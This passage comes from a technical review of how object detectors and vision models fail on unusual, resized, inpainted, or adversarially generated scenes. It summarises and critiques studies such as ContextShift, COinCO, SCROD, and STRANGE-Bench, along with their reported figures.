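final prediction = p × (object alone) + (1 − p) × (object and scene)

Here p is the model's confidence in the object-only prediction. If that prediction gives "mug" a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.1, the combined probability is 0.73 when p is 0.9 and 0.31 when p is 0.3. CRTNet outperformed Faster R-CNN, and its pattern of errors across the rendered scenes was closer to people's. But the weighting only partly solved the problem, since CRTNet's accuracy on the medium-sized pasted objects still fell from 91.5% in the original photographs to 51.1% in unfitting scenes.

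### Giant toothbrushes

People and detectors differ most clearly in how they handle objects of the wrong size. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) gave 60 people one second to search rendered scenes for a named object, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. In some scenes the object was three to four times its proper size. Among objects that people could easily name in isolation, they missed 29% of the giant ones and 16% of the normal ones. Even when they looked straight at the object, they missed 24% of the giant ones and 12% of the normal ones. When the researchers enlarged the whole scene along with the object, people found it almost every time, so its size on the screen did not cause the misses.

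Three detectors, Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO, gave the giant objects scores at least as high as the normal ones. They also misidentified objects in other images. Faster R-CNN, for example, gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was five times larger than a nearby hand. Eckstein and colleagues argued that people avoid such false detections by quickly dismissing anything of the wrong size, but sometimes miss a real object as a result. People missed giant objects more often than normal ones through most of the experiment, but the gap narrowed in the last of five blocks of trials, which the researchers took as a sign that people were learning to expect the unusual sizes.

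The comparison with detectors is narrower than the title implies. The detectors could recognize only three of the target classes: toothbrush, parking meter and computer mouse. Enlarging an object also gives a detector more pixels, which could hide any drop in detection caused by the wrong size. The scenes that were enlarged as a whole could have tested this, but the published comparison covers only normal and giant objects.

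### Newer detectors on new backgrounds

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) measures how often detectors miss the moved object itself, which the elephant study does not report. It tests five detectors, from Faster R-CNN to the recent YOLO26 and RF-DETR, on altered COCO photographs. Moving an object within its own scene reduced AP by only about 6% on average. Enlarging it improved AP slightly, in line with the giant-object result. Shrinking an object roughly doubled the number of misses, and rotating it nearly doubled them.

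Replacing the background had a larger effect. The researchers placed single objects from 30 classes on photographs of other places, and misses rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. Faster R-CNN had the largest rise, missing more than three times as many objects as before. False detections fell, partly because the researchers had chosen backgrounds with no detectable objects.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also checked whether the detectors had found these objects but scored them too low. On the least fitting backgrounds, the share of objects with any well-placed box, whatever its confidence score, fell by 22.5%. Where a box remained, its average score fell by only 3.3%. They concluded that the detectors mostly failed to propose the object. But the 3.3% figure excludes every object that lost its box, so it understates how far the scores fell.

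The researchers measured how well an object fitted a background using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), a score from −1 to 1 for how much more or less often than chance the two occur together. Detectors did best on backgrounds with an intermediate fit, where the share of objects with a well-placed box fell by 3.6%, compared with 9.9% on the best-fitting backgrounds. One explanation they offer is that a familiar setting creates precise expectations about lighting, scale and position, which a pasted object then violates. They found a weaker version of the same pattern in unedited COCO photographs, so pasting can't be the whole cause.

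Not every detector is this sensitive. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tested a seal detector by placing 44 seals in each of 15 settings, including offices and cities. The detector missed only 42 of the 660 seals (6.4%), and almost none in offices or cities. It missed the most on beaches (31.8% of the seals there), followed by rocky and winter scenes, where sand, rocks or snow sometimes obscured the animal. Beaches are a natural place for seals, so a background that hid the seal affected this detector more than one where the seal didn't belong. The detector had found all 44 seals in the original photographs, which would have made them easier to detect than average.

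### Replacing objects by inpainting

Inpainting avoids the hard edges of a cut-out by generating the new object together with the pixels around it. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) used it to build COinCO, a collection of 97,722 altered COCO photographs. In each photograph, they chose an object at random, masked the area around it, and had Stable Diffusion, an image generator, fill that area with an object from a randomly chosen COCO class. Inpainting can also put unexpected objects into street scenes.

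Three vision-language models then judged whether each new object was in context, based on its location, its size and whether it could plausibly appear with the other objects. An object that failed any one of these criteria was out of context. Yang and colleagues kept only the 73,929 images on whose label all three models agreed. Of these, 64,879 were out of context and 9,050 were in context, a predictable imbalance when the object's class is chosen at random. In a sample of 1,000 images, people agreed with the label 95.1% of the time. The reasons for the labels are less certain, because in 164 of the sampled images the models agreed that the object was out of context but disagreed on at least one criterion.

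For COinCO, Yang and colleagues also trained a model to guess from the surroundings which class of object had originally occupied the masked area. Its first guess was right 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.25% for random guessing, and the correct class was among its top five guesses 42.8% of the time. Part of this accuracy may come from the size and shape of the mask. A simpler method that used only the names of the other objects scored 1.54%, so the names alone capture little of the information in a scene.

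The collection is less useful for measuring missed objects. In a preliminary test on 1,000 images that people had checked, YOLOv8x found 67.9% of the successfully inpainted objects, while Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, found only 38.7%. Both rates are low, but the test did not compare in-context with out-of-context objects, and some inpainted objects were poorly drawn. Yang and colleagues then used YOLOv8x to filter the images. If it missed the inpainted object, they regenerated the image up to two times and discarded it if YOLOv8x still missed the object. The finished collection therefore excludes the objects that YOLOv8x missed, which probably makes it easier for other detectors than an unfiltered sample would be.

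Yang and colleagues found that two newer image generators, Flux and Qwen Image, produced more realistic pictures but were worse at putting an object where it did not belong.

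## Which generated scenes make detectors fail?

Yang and colleagues discarded images in which YOLOv8x missed the new object, but those are usually the images a tester wants. Some researchers look for them by sampling, which means generating many unusual scenes without using the detector and counting its errors afterwards. Others search for them, using the detector's output to steer each new scene towards an error. Searching can find failures that would rarely appear in random scenes.

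### Odd objects on the road

Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, used sampling. They started with LostAndFound, a collection of street photographs with small obstacles, such as toys, on the road. They kept the 179 test images that had exactly one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels. For each new object, they then:

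1. drew up to four random nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and joined them into a prompt ending in "hybrid"
2. masked an oval where the original object stood
3. cut out a square of 512 by 512 pixels around the oval and had a version of Stable Diffusion fill it
4. put the square back, and discarded the image if no new object had appeared.

Twenty attempts per photograph gave 3,539 usable images. For a second set, they asked ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in street scenes. It listed mostly animals and household items, including flamingos and sofas. They inpainted these into photographs from NuImages, a collection of car-camera images, and kept 4,102 of the results.

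The test covered four open-vocabulary detectors and Faster R-CNN. The open-vocabulary detectors received five vague prompts because a mixture of four random nouns has no obvious name. An object counted as found if a box with a score of at least 0.1 overlapped its labelled box with an IoU above 0.5. The table gives the percentage of LostAndFound objects that each detector missed, with real objects in the first column of figures and synthetic ones in the others.

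| Prompt | Grounding DINO, real | Grounding DINO | OmDet-Turbo | MDETR | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 14.0 | 16.4 | 24.8 | 37.7 | 89.2 |
| "object . animal . person" | 6.7 | 15.6 | 19.9 | 36.9 | 71.7 |
| "object on the street" | 9.5 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 30.6 | 49.4 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 34.1 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 40.0 | 98.8 |
| "something on the street" | 44.1 | 54.3 | 81.5 | 43.4 | 90.8 |

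The miss rate of an open-vocabulary detector depends on the prompt as well as the detector. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 25 of the 179 real objects and 582 of the 3,539 synthetic ones. With "something on the street", which means nearly the same thing, it missed more than three times as many in the same images (79 real and 1,921 synthetic). The best prompt also varied by detector. "Object on the street" worked best for YOLO-World and MDETR, but Grounding DINO missed far fewer synthetic objects with "object".

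Many of the synthetic misses may be due to the labels, because the labelled box is the original object's and the new object doesn't always fill it. Mütze and colleagues tested Grounding DINO with the prompt "object" and measured the area under its precision-recall curve, a score similar to AP. When they lowered the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.1, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.81 on the synthetic objects, but only from 0.65 to 0.68 on the real ones.

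Faster R-CNN missed 79% of the real objects and 38% of the synthetic ones, but it also drew about 11 unmatched boxes per synthetic image, compared with about 4 per real image. The two sets of street scenes differ mainly in one object per image, so the two tests may have used different settings, and the lower miss rate may not be a real improvement.

Mütze and colleagues also checked whether Grounding DINO was detecting the inpainted objects or just traces of editing. With the prompt "object on the street", it found 175 of 179 plain white ovals (98%) and 162 of 179 grey ones. It found only 1 of 16 patches of copied road surface, and none of 21 places where inpainting had erased the object and left only road. Inpainting alone didn't trigger a detection, but a hard outline usually did. The detector found only 74% of the inpainted objects, fewer than the white ovals, so blending an object smoothly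 into the road may itself make it harder to detect.

### The object or its position

To find out why the detector missed some objects, Mütze and colleagues counted the misses in each scene. They made three more versions of the synthetic set, with slightly different generator settings and new random objects. The detector missed nothing in most scenes and almost everything in a few. The counts per scene correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 between the four versions, and at 0.44 to 0.61 with the counts of missed real objects.

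All the synthetic objects in a scene filled the same oval, so they shared the same position, size and stretch of road behind them. To vary the position, the researchers chose several scenes and made 2,000 copies of each, placing a random object in a 100-by-130-pixel box at a random point on or beside the road. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in particular parts of each image. In scenes where it had missed nearly everything at the original spot, it found many objects elsewhere. The misses still clustered when the researchers repeated the test on NuImages with "robot" as the only object.

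The researchers concluded that an object's position matters more than what the object is. There is good evidence that position has an effect, but no one part of the image was always difficult. The clusters of failures moved from scene to scene and changed with the detector and the prompt.

The evidence that the kind of object matters little is weaker. The robot test kept the kind of object constant, so it could not measure that effect. The correlations use totals for 20 random objects, which average out any differences between them. Placing robots, sofas and flamingos at the same set of points would measure the effects of both position and kind of object. Position also affects scale and contrast, because a box of fixed size represents a small object near the camera or an enormous one far away, and the road behind it may be bright or dark. Some of the blind spots may therefore be due to the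 wrong scale or too little contrast.

### Varying one car at a time

Random nouns give variety but little control. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) wanted to change a car's type, colour, angle, size and surroundings separately, but a single text prompt was too unreliable. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a blue sports car rotated by 50 degrees on a grey background, it got the angle wrong, cropped the car and sometimes confused the two colours.

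They therefore used a chain of models. The first cuts a car out of a photograph (4 seconds on an A100, a processor for AI work), and the second repaints it in a chosen colour (20 seconds). The third draws it from another angle, and an upscaler sharpens the result (21 seconds for both steps). The program then shrinks and places the car, and a final model paints the surroundings, including shadows and reflections (5 seconds).

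The errors depended on details such as the object's size, angle and colour. The detector FCOS labelled a purple SUV on a foggy beach a bus in all 16 versions of the background. When the car was made larger, FCOS labelled it correctly in 13 of the 16. It also labelled a purple coupe in a foggy street a suitcase in all 16 versions, and turning the car by 10 degrees corrected all 16 errors. RetinaNet mislabelled an orange car on a rainy lawn but not a black one.

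On plain coloured backgrounds, average error rates ranged from 7% for the largest YOLOv5 model to 59% for the smallest. Boreiko and colleagues argued that an error specific to one detector is unlikely to come from a badly drawn car. For example, Faster R-CNN labelled a small sports car on grey as an aeroplane every time, while the largest YOLOv5 model always got it right. By the same reasoning, an error that all detectors share may come from the image. All five failed on 83% to 98% of the images of a black sports car turned by 90 degrees on blue, and their most common wrong labels included aeroplane, mouse, kite and giraffe. People would need to check those images before attributing the errors to the detectors.

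Finding such narrow errors requires a fine grid. Testing ten values for each of five attributes makes 100,000 combinations. Even if the tester reuses the repainted and rotated cars, painting 100,000 backgrounds at 5 seconds each takes about six days, and painting sixteen versions of each would take three months. Boreiko and colleagues called for a more efficient search.

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes borrowing fractional designs from statistics. Five factors with two values each give 32 combinations. A fractional design tests 8 of them, chosen so that each value of every factor appears equally often. The tester then checks how much of the variation in the model's error each factor explains.

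Eight images cannot separate the effect of one factor from the joint effects of some pairs of other factors. This matters here because the bus and suitcase errors depended on several attributes at once. Sarkar's experiments also don't show the saving in images, because the diagnoses used 5,000 images of simple shapes and 400 computer-drawn scenes.

Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, used broader categories. They generated 5,453 aerial pictures with Google's Imagen 3, covering 304 combinations of scene type, season and weather. They asked for all the attribute values equally often, but the generator did not always follow the prompt. They used a second model to check what each picture showed, and edited some pictures to fill gaps in coverage.

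The test covered three types of detector, each trained separately on three collections of real aerial photographs. AP on urban scenes was more than one point below the overall result in all nine cases. The same was true of industrial scenes in seven cases and desert scenes in two. Researchers could look for the weakness on urban scenes in real photographs, although "urban" covers many possible causes, including shadows, crowded vehicles and rooftop equipment.

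### Strange poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) combined sampling and searching in an early experiment, reported in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They used 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, and a renderer, a program that draws a 3D model from any angle. Six numbers set the pose, three for position and three for rotation. They mainly tested Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

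The classifier correctly labelled 83% of the pictures rendered from ordinary viewpoints. When the 30 objects were positioned and rotated at random, its median accuracy per object was 3.09%. Turning an object by as little as 8 degrees could change a correct label to a wrong one. Across the 30 objects, the classifier used 990 of the 1,000 possible labels.

The 3.09% figure does not estimate performance on real roads, because it covers a space in which an upside-down bus is as likely as an upright one and some objects are far from the camera. The renderer placed the objects on plain backgrounds, so the result concerns pose, not context.

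Alcorn and colleagues then tested other models on the images that Inception-v3 had misclassified most confidently. The detector YOLOv3 got 75.5% of them wrong, counting only the 13 objects whose classes it knew. AlexNet, another classifier, got 99.9% wrong. The researchers described these errors as transferring between models, but in a separate test AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong were hardly worse for AlexNet than any others. The paper gives no random-pose baseline for YOLOv3, so the 75.5% shows that the detector also fails on strange poses, but not that these poses are especially difficult for it.

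Random search over poses made the classifier give a particular wrong label in 78% of attempts. A gradient search, which repeatedly adjusted the pose to make that label more likely, succeeded in 92%. The advantage was modest, probably because a pose has only six numbers and many poses produced wrong labels. A second gradient search, using a renderer designed to supply gradients directly, succeeded in only 32%, but its images were of lower quality, so the results are not directly comparable.

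### Steering the background towards an error

A background takes far more than six numbers to describe, so random search is less practical. Zarei and colleagues searched for surroundings that make a detector fail on an unchanged vehicle. A segmentation model outlined the car, and they marked everything outside the outline. Stable Diffusion then filled the marked area from prompts describing scenes such as yellow autumn foliage, fog, snow, glare, night or a dust storm.

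Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until an image remains. It works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. At each step, Zarei and colleagues adjusted the noise to increase the detector's error:

new noise = ε + α × (∂L/∂z) × (∂z/∂ε)

Here ε is the current noise (in the earlier formula, it was a limit on pixel changes), z is the latent at that step, α is the step size, and L is the detection loss, which grows as the class or box becomes less accurate. The two derivatives are the effect of the latent on the loss and the effect of the noise on the latent, in that order. By the chain rule, their product is the effect of the noise on the loss.

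In a simplified example, the noise and the latent are each a single number. If raising the noise by 1 raises the latent by 0.5, and raising the latent by 1 increases the loss by 0.2, then raising the noise by 1 increases the loss by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the method adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the noise. The real method does this for thousands of numbers at once.

Unlike a pixel attack, this method has no cap on the change to each pixel and relies on the prompt and the denoising steps to keep the scene plausible. (Attackers can also use such gradients to optimise a pattern painted on the car itself.)

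The detector failed on 6.58% of the images the method generated. It usually recognised the vehicle easily, and in a sample of 76 car images, its average confidence in the correct box was 0.91. A set of 81 failed car images included 46 missed objects, 27 false detections and 24 mislabelled objects, with more than one error in some images. Zarei and colleagues selected images by type of failure, so these counts don't show which type is most common.

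The paper has no unguided baseline, which would use the same cars and prompts with α set to zero. Without one, we can't tell how much the guidance contributed to the 6.58% failure rate. If 6% of the unguided images also caused failures, the guidance added almost nothing, but if only 0.5% did, it made failures 13 times as common. The prompts alone could easily cause some errors, since many asked for fog, darkness or glare, and Zarei and colleagues noticed that the failed images often had low contrast, fog or autumn foliage.

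The paper doesn't give the total number of images either. If the 81 failed car images and 11 failed truck images make up 6.58% of the total, there were about 1,400 images. But 6.58% also matches 5 out of 76, and 76 is the size of the sample mentioned above.

*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) describes a related method for LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers. The method generates adversarial samples in parallel with ordinary ones, which would make the comparison easier. It also leaves the early denoising steps unguided so that the model can set the scene's overall layout before the search begins.

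The evidence that Zarei and colleagues' images are realistic is mixed. They found no significant difference in similarity to the original photograph between images that made detectors fail and other images. But similarity to one photograph is a poor measure of realism, since a realistic snow scene looks very different from a summer road. Some images contained uneven road markings or unnatural objects. The researchers also turned the images that caused failures into short videos, and the failures persisted. This suggests the errors don't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels, although each video started from one of those images and was meant to stay consistent with it.

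### Searching from a description in words

Other methods need no starting photograph. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, state the aim as follows:

find an image x in S(text) such that M(x) is in A(text)

S(text) is the set of images that fit a description, such as "a dog sitting on the floor". M(x) is the model's answer for image x, and A(text) is the set of answers that would count as wrong. The first condition, that x belongs to S(text), is the difficult one because nobody can list every image that fits a description. Without it, a search could generate a picture of a cat and count the model's correct answer, "cat", as an error.

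Like Zarei and colleagues' method, this one guides a diffusion model, but it uses a better gradient. Early in the process the image is mostly noise, so a classifier's response to it is unreliable. The method therefore takes a few large denoising steps to get a rough preview of the finished picture, calculates the gradient from that preview, and then takes the next small step. It also generates an ordinary companion image and limits how much the adversarial image can differ from it.

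The companion image supplies the baseline that Zarei and colleagues' results lack:

relative success rate = pairs with a correct companion and a wrong adversarial image / all pairs with a correct companion

Suppose there are 100 pairs, and the model classifies the companion correctly in 80 of them but gets the adversarial image wrong in 50 of those 80. The rate is 50/80, or 62.5%. The other 20 pairs don't count because the model misclassified the companion.

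Hu and colleagues also made the test stricter by using broader classes, so that mistaking one kind of shark for another does not count as a success. When they guided the search with one classifier, ResNet-50, and averaged the results over six classifiers, the relative success rate was 47.9%, compared with 34.9% for the best earlier method. Each image took about 7 seconds, compared with 3 for the earlier method. With the settings in their main comparison, the new method came first in seven of eight tests and lost the eighth to a pixel attack, by 57.4% to 63.7%. In another test, with a different guiding classifier, the previews raised the rate from 43.3% to 60.1%.

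The method sometimes worked by making a plausible change to the scene, such as adding fog around a castle. It also generated 3D objects, with a success rate of 92.2%. But ResNet-50 recognised only 21.5% of the ordinary 3D objects, so the 92.2% is based on a small and probably unrepresentative share of them.

The images were less effective against vision-language models. Hu and colleagues asked the models to choose between a police car, an ambulance, a taxi and a school bus. The success rate was 97.5% for the model that had guided the search, 35.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 22.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Hu and colleagues did not test object detectors.

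Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, searched for wording, instead of noise, that would make a classifier fail. For a prompt to succeed, the classifier had to mislabel a large share of the images made from it, and those images still had to match a plain description such as "a photo of a cat". They began with 20 prompts for each of ten animals and used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful prompts, recombines them and makes occasional random changes. After eight generations, it had found prompts resembling "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day".

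The classifier that guided the search misclassified more than 84% of the images from the final prompts. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, correctly classified only 38% of a set of 1,000 such images. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same kind, did better. The search had used CLIP to check that the images matched their descriptions, and that check is weak because CLIP is bad at recognizing these images. Jia and colleagues also tested segmentation and question answering but not detection.

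Searching through prompts has the advantage that testers can read the result. They can remove "green" or "foggy" from the prompt, generate another hundred images and see whether the errors stop. With optimised noise, they have to work out from the picture what went wrong.

### Cost, realism, diversity and failure rates

Sampling is slow when failures are rare. If a detector fails on one scene in 10,000, a tester must generate 10,000 scenes on average to find one failure, which takes about 14 hours at 5 seconds per scene. Gradient-based search may need far fewer images, but each takes longer because the method repeatedly runs the target model and calculates gradients. It also requires access to the model's internals, or to a similar model whose errors carry over to the target. The genetic search needs only the target model's outputs.

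Labelling images can take more work than producing them. Panev and colleagues had two vision-language models propose 53,885 vehicle boxes, of which a person approved only 58.5%. Checking every box at the published speed of about one second each takes 15 hours, while drawing the approved boxes by hand at 26 seconds each would take about 228 hours. However, the checker could only reject boxes, not add them, so a vehicle that both models missed stays unlabelled, and a detector that finds it is given a false positive.

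Unrealistic images are a problem for both strategies, but searching can make the problem worse because it selects for generator faults that confuse the detector, which would otherwise appear in sampled images only by chance. A search may also find a fine pixel pattern that confuses the detector but has nothing to do with the visible scene. Testing the same image on other detectors, or after resizing and compression, would help rule this out.

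A large set of generated images can be less diverse than its size suggests. Mütze and colleagues' thousands of random objects appear in only 179 street scenes, and Zarei and colleagues started from just six photographs of cars. Searches tend to produce even less variety, because they keep changing a scene in whatever way already makes the detector do worse. Repeating the search from many starting points would reduce this problem, and so would choosing unusual combinations in advance, as Gairola and colleagues do.

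Only sampling gives a direct estimate of how common a failure is, and the estimate applies to the mix of scenes the researchers chose. Suppose a detector misses 20% of cars in fog and 2% in clear weather. If half the synthetic scenes are foggy, it misses 11% overall. If only 5% of real driving is in fog, it misses 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.9%, on real roads. Panev and colleagues deliberately balanced their scenes, which is useful for comparing urban and desert scenes but makes the overall average a poor forecast of the failure rate in real use.

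A tester can use the two strategies in turn. After a search, the tester might suspect that fog and yellow foliage together cause misses. They could then generate 1,000 scenes with both, 1,000 with only the fog and 1,000 with only the foliage, all without guidance. If the detector missed the car in 80 of the scenes with both, the estimated miss rate for that combination would be 8%, regardless of how long the search took.

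## Do newer and larger models still rely on which objects usually appear together?

Gairola and colleagues note that researchers had studied reliance on which objects usually appear together mainly in older networks, and often assumed that better designs and more training data would remove it. In November 2026, Gairola's team tested that assumption on five families of models, some trained on about 100,000 photographs and others on about two billion captioned images. They chose unusual combinations of objects in advance instead of searching for failures.

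### A score for how well two objects go together

They scored each pair of classes with NPMI, the measure that *ContextShift* applied to objects and backgrounds:

NPMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of images that contain class a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. The number of objects and their positions don't affect either share.

Take an invented collection of 100,000 images, with a toaster in 200 and a microwave in 1,500. If the two were unrelated, about 3 images would show both. In fact 60 do, which is 20 times as many:

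NPMI = log 20 / −log 0.0006 = 3.00 / 7.42 = 0.40

Cars appear in 12,000 of the images, so chance predicts 24 images with a toaster and a car. Only 2 exist:

NPMI = log (1/12) / −log 0.00002 = −2.48 / 10.82 = −0.23

The denominator makes rare and common classes comparable. Suppose two classes appear only with each other. If they share 10 images, the numerator is log 10,000, or 9.2. If they share 10,000 images, it is log 10, or 2.3. Dividing by −log p(a, b) gives 1 in both cases. For a pair that never shares an image, the formula is undefined because it contains the logarithm of zero, so researchers usually assign the lowest score, −1.

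NPMI agrees fairly well with common sense. Five people rated how often 200 pairs of objects occur together in real life, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with NPMI.

### Photographs with usual and unusual companions

Gairola and colleagues took each of COCO's 80 classes as the "anchor" and ranked the other classes by their NPMI with it. They counted the top fifth as typical companions and the bottom fifth as atypical ones. The typical set contained photographs that showed the anchor with at least one typical companion and no atypical ones. The atypical set contained photographs that showed it with at least one atypical companion and no typical ones. The typicality gap is a model's score on the typical set minus its score on the atypical set.

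| Model | Published | Type | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 backbone | 2023 | Detector | 9.5 |
| Co-DINO, Swin-L backbone | 2023 | Detector | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | 2024 | Open-vocabulary detector | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | Trained on unlabelled images | 8.6 |
| CLIP | 2021 | Matches images with text | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | 2023 | Matches images with text | 11.0 |

The backbone is the part of a detector that turns the image into features. Comparisons are safest between models of the same type, because each type is scored differently. The detectors' gaps are in average precision (AP) for boxes, while CLIP and OpenCLIP only rank images by class. DINOv3's gap is in F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

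All six models did worse with unusual companions, but the size of the gap is uncertain. There were 3,501 typical photographs and only 389 atypical ones, so the researchers dropped most of the typical ones to balance the numbers for each anchor. Sixteen anchors had no atypical photographs, and 28 of the other 64 had fewer than three. The gap also depended on the cut-off. For another training run of the ResNet-50 Co-DINO, it was 9.2 points using the top and bottom fifths but only 4.9 using the top and bottom tenths. If unusual companions were the whole cause, the more extreme tenths should have produced the wider gap.

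The balancing also didn't match object size or crowding, so the atypical photographs may have been harder for other reasons. On photographs from Objects365, another large collection, the same detector's gap was 4.6 points when the researchers ranked pairs by that collection's own counts. The weakness therefore appears outside COCO too, but 9 points is probably too high as a general figure.

### Scenes that no photograph shows

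Some pairs, such as a toaster and a giraffe, never appear together in COCO's 117,266 labelled training images. About 15.5% of all possible pairs are missing from the training images and 49.1% from the much smaller validation set. To cover them, Gairola and colleagues generated a collection called STRANGE-Bench in five stages:

1. They drew an anchor and up to five companions. The companions were either all typical (usually an NPMI of at least 0.1) or all atypical (−0.1 or below, or never seen with the anchor). The same rule applied between companions.
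2. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, planned where each object should go and wrote a one-sentence caption describing the layout. A simpler program planned about a fifth of the scenes.
3. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew the scene from the caption, making up to three attempts. SAM3, a segmentation model, outlined each object, and these outlines supplied the ground-truth boxes.
4. Grounding DINO looked for duplicates and objects that nobody had requested, and the researchers rejected scenes that had them. SAM3 and OWLv2 then made a second check.
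5. The researchers dropped scenes with a missing object and cut the typical and atypical sets to the same size for each number of companions.

Of the rendered scenes, 44.6% passed, leaving 5,523 scenes with 17,332 labelled objects.

As with COinCO, the filtering probably makes the collection easier, because SAM3 had to find every object. Grounding DINO has a further advantage because the researchers had also used it as a checker, removing scenes in which it confidently reported an extra object. Its scores are therefore probably too high.

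### What happens as companions are added

The table gives the typicality gap on STRANGE-Bench for three models. When the scenes contain no companion objects, the two sets differ only in their backgrounds, which are natural in one set and unusual in the other.

| Companions | Co-DINO, ResNet-50 | Grounding DINO | DINOv3, fine-tuned on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 11.7 |
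| 2 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 34.3 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 40.6 |

The detectors' gaps widened with the second companion and then leveled off. Co-DINO's gap reached 10.8 points with five companions, but those scenes all came from the simpler layout program, so the increase may be unrelated to the fifth companion. The gaps for CLIP and OpenCLIP kept growing with more companions. LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model that listed the objects in words, had smaller gaps that did not grow.

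Part of DINOv3's 40-point gap comes from the scoring. A class counts as found only if the classifier gives it a score of at least 0.5. If appearing with unusual objects lowers a giraffe's score from 0.6 to 0.4, the giraffe counts as missed, even if it still ranks above every absent class. AP depends on the ranking, so the same drop might not lower a detector's AP.

Adding companion objects lowered Co-DINO's AP about twice as much when the companions were out of place as when they suited the scene. With four companions instead of none, AP fell from 90.8 to 85.5 on the typical scenes and from 87.9 to 77.3 on the atypical ones. Crowding can't explain the gap between the two sets because both have the same number of objects.

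Object size is an unlikely explanation too. In scenes with companions, the median object's share of the image differed by at most 0.66 percentage points between the two sets. The researchers also made scenes with one companion and an anchor covering no more than 4% of the image, and Co-DINO's gap there was only 2.2 points. They did not repeat this test with several companions, where the gap is wider.

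Pairs that never occur together in the training images were not clearly harder than rare ones. Co-DINO scored 83.3 on the main set of never-seen combinations, which have one or two companions. On the atypical scenes, it scored 87.0 with one companion and 79.0 with two. This comparison is imprecise because about half of the pairs in the atypical scenes had also never occurred together. In scenes with four companions where no two classes had ever shared a training image, Co-DINO scored 69.9, compared with 77.3 on the ordinary atypical scenes, but such scenes were possible for only 28 anchor classes.

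The image generator affects the size of the gap. Gairola and colleagues redrew some scenes with a smaller version of Stable Diffusion. In scenes with three companions, Co-DINO's gap rose from 7.6 to 10.6 points, while Grounding DINO's fell from 3.6 to 1.8. Badly drawn objects are unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, since people had little trouble naming the anchors in an early version of the collection.

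### More data or a larger model

Newer models usually have more parameters and are trained on more data, so Gairola and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in one or the other. The gaps below are averages over STRANGE-Bench scenes with zero to four companions.

| Comparison | What increased | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP to OpenCLIP | Data, from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs | 10.8 to 14.7 |
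| DINOv1 to DINOv2 to DINOv3 | Data, from about 1.3 million to 142 million to 1.7 billion images | 19.3 to 21.5 to 23.9 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 | Model size | 16.5 to 11.0 |
| DINOv3, ViT-S to ViT-H+ | Model size | 28.1 to 19.8 |

More data did not narrow the gap, either here or on the COCO photographs, where it widened from 9.5 points for CLIP to 11.0 for OpenCLIP. This may be because a larger collection of everyday pictures contains the same regularities, and the model learns them more thoroughly. But CLIP and OpenCLIP were trained on different collections, and the three DINO models also differ in training method, so these comparisons don't show that the amount of data alone widened the gap.

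Larger models had smaller gaps, though the improvement slowed. OpenCLIP's gap was 11.4 points for the second-largest model and 11.0 for the largest. Part of the earlier improvement came from smaller image patches. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are about the same size, but using patches 16 pixels wide instead of 32 reduced the gap from 16.5 to 14.7 points.

In the detector Co-DINO, replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with the larger Swin-L cut the gap on COCO photographs from 9.5 to 5.4 points. Swin-L also has a different design, so its size may not explain the whole reduction. Training the Swin-L version three times as long gave a gap of 5.6 points, and first training it on Objects365 gave a gap of 5.7.

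Judging by the typicality gap alone can understate the benefit of a larger model. DINOv3's score on the never-seen combinations rose from 19.0 for the smallest model to 52.8 for the largest, while its typicality gap fell by less than a third.

Backgrounds cause a similar weakness in many kinds of model. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted cut-out objects onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had erased the original object. They measured how closely the new object's class resembled the old one's, based on how ten image classifiers represent the classes. For a background that once held a hen, another bird is a close match and a television is a distant one. All 35 models they tested became less accurate as the distance grew, losing about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and most distant pairings. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for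 the object's position and size and for the pasted edges.

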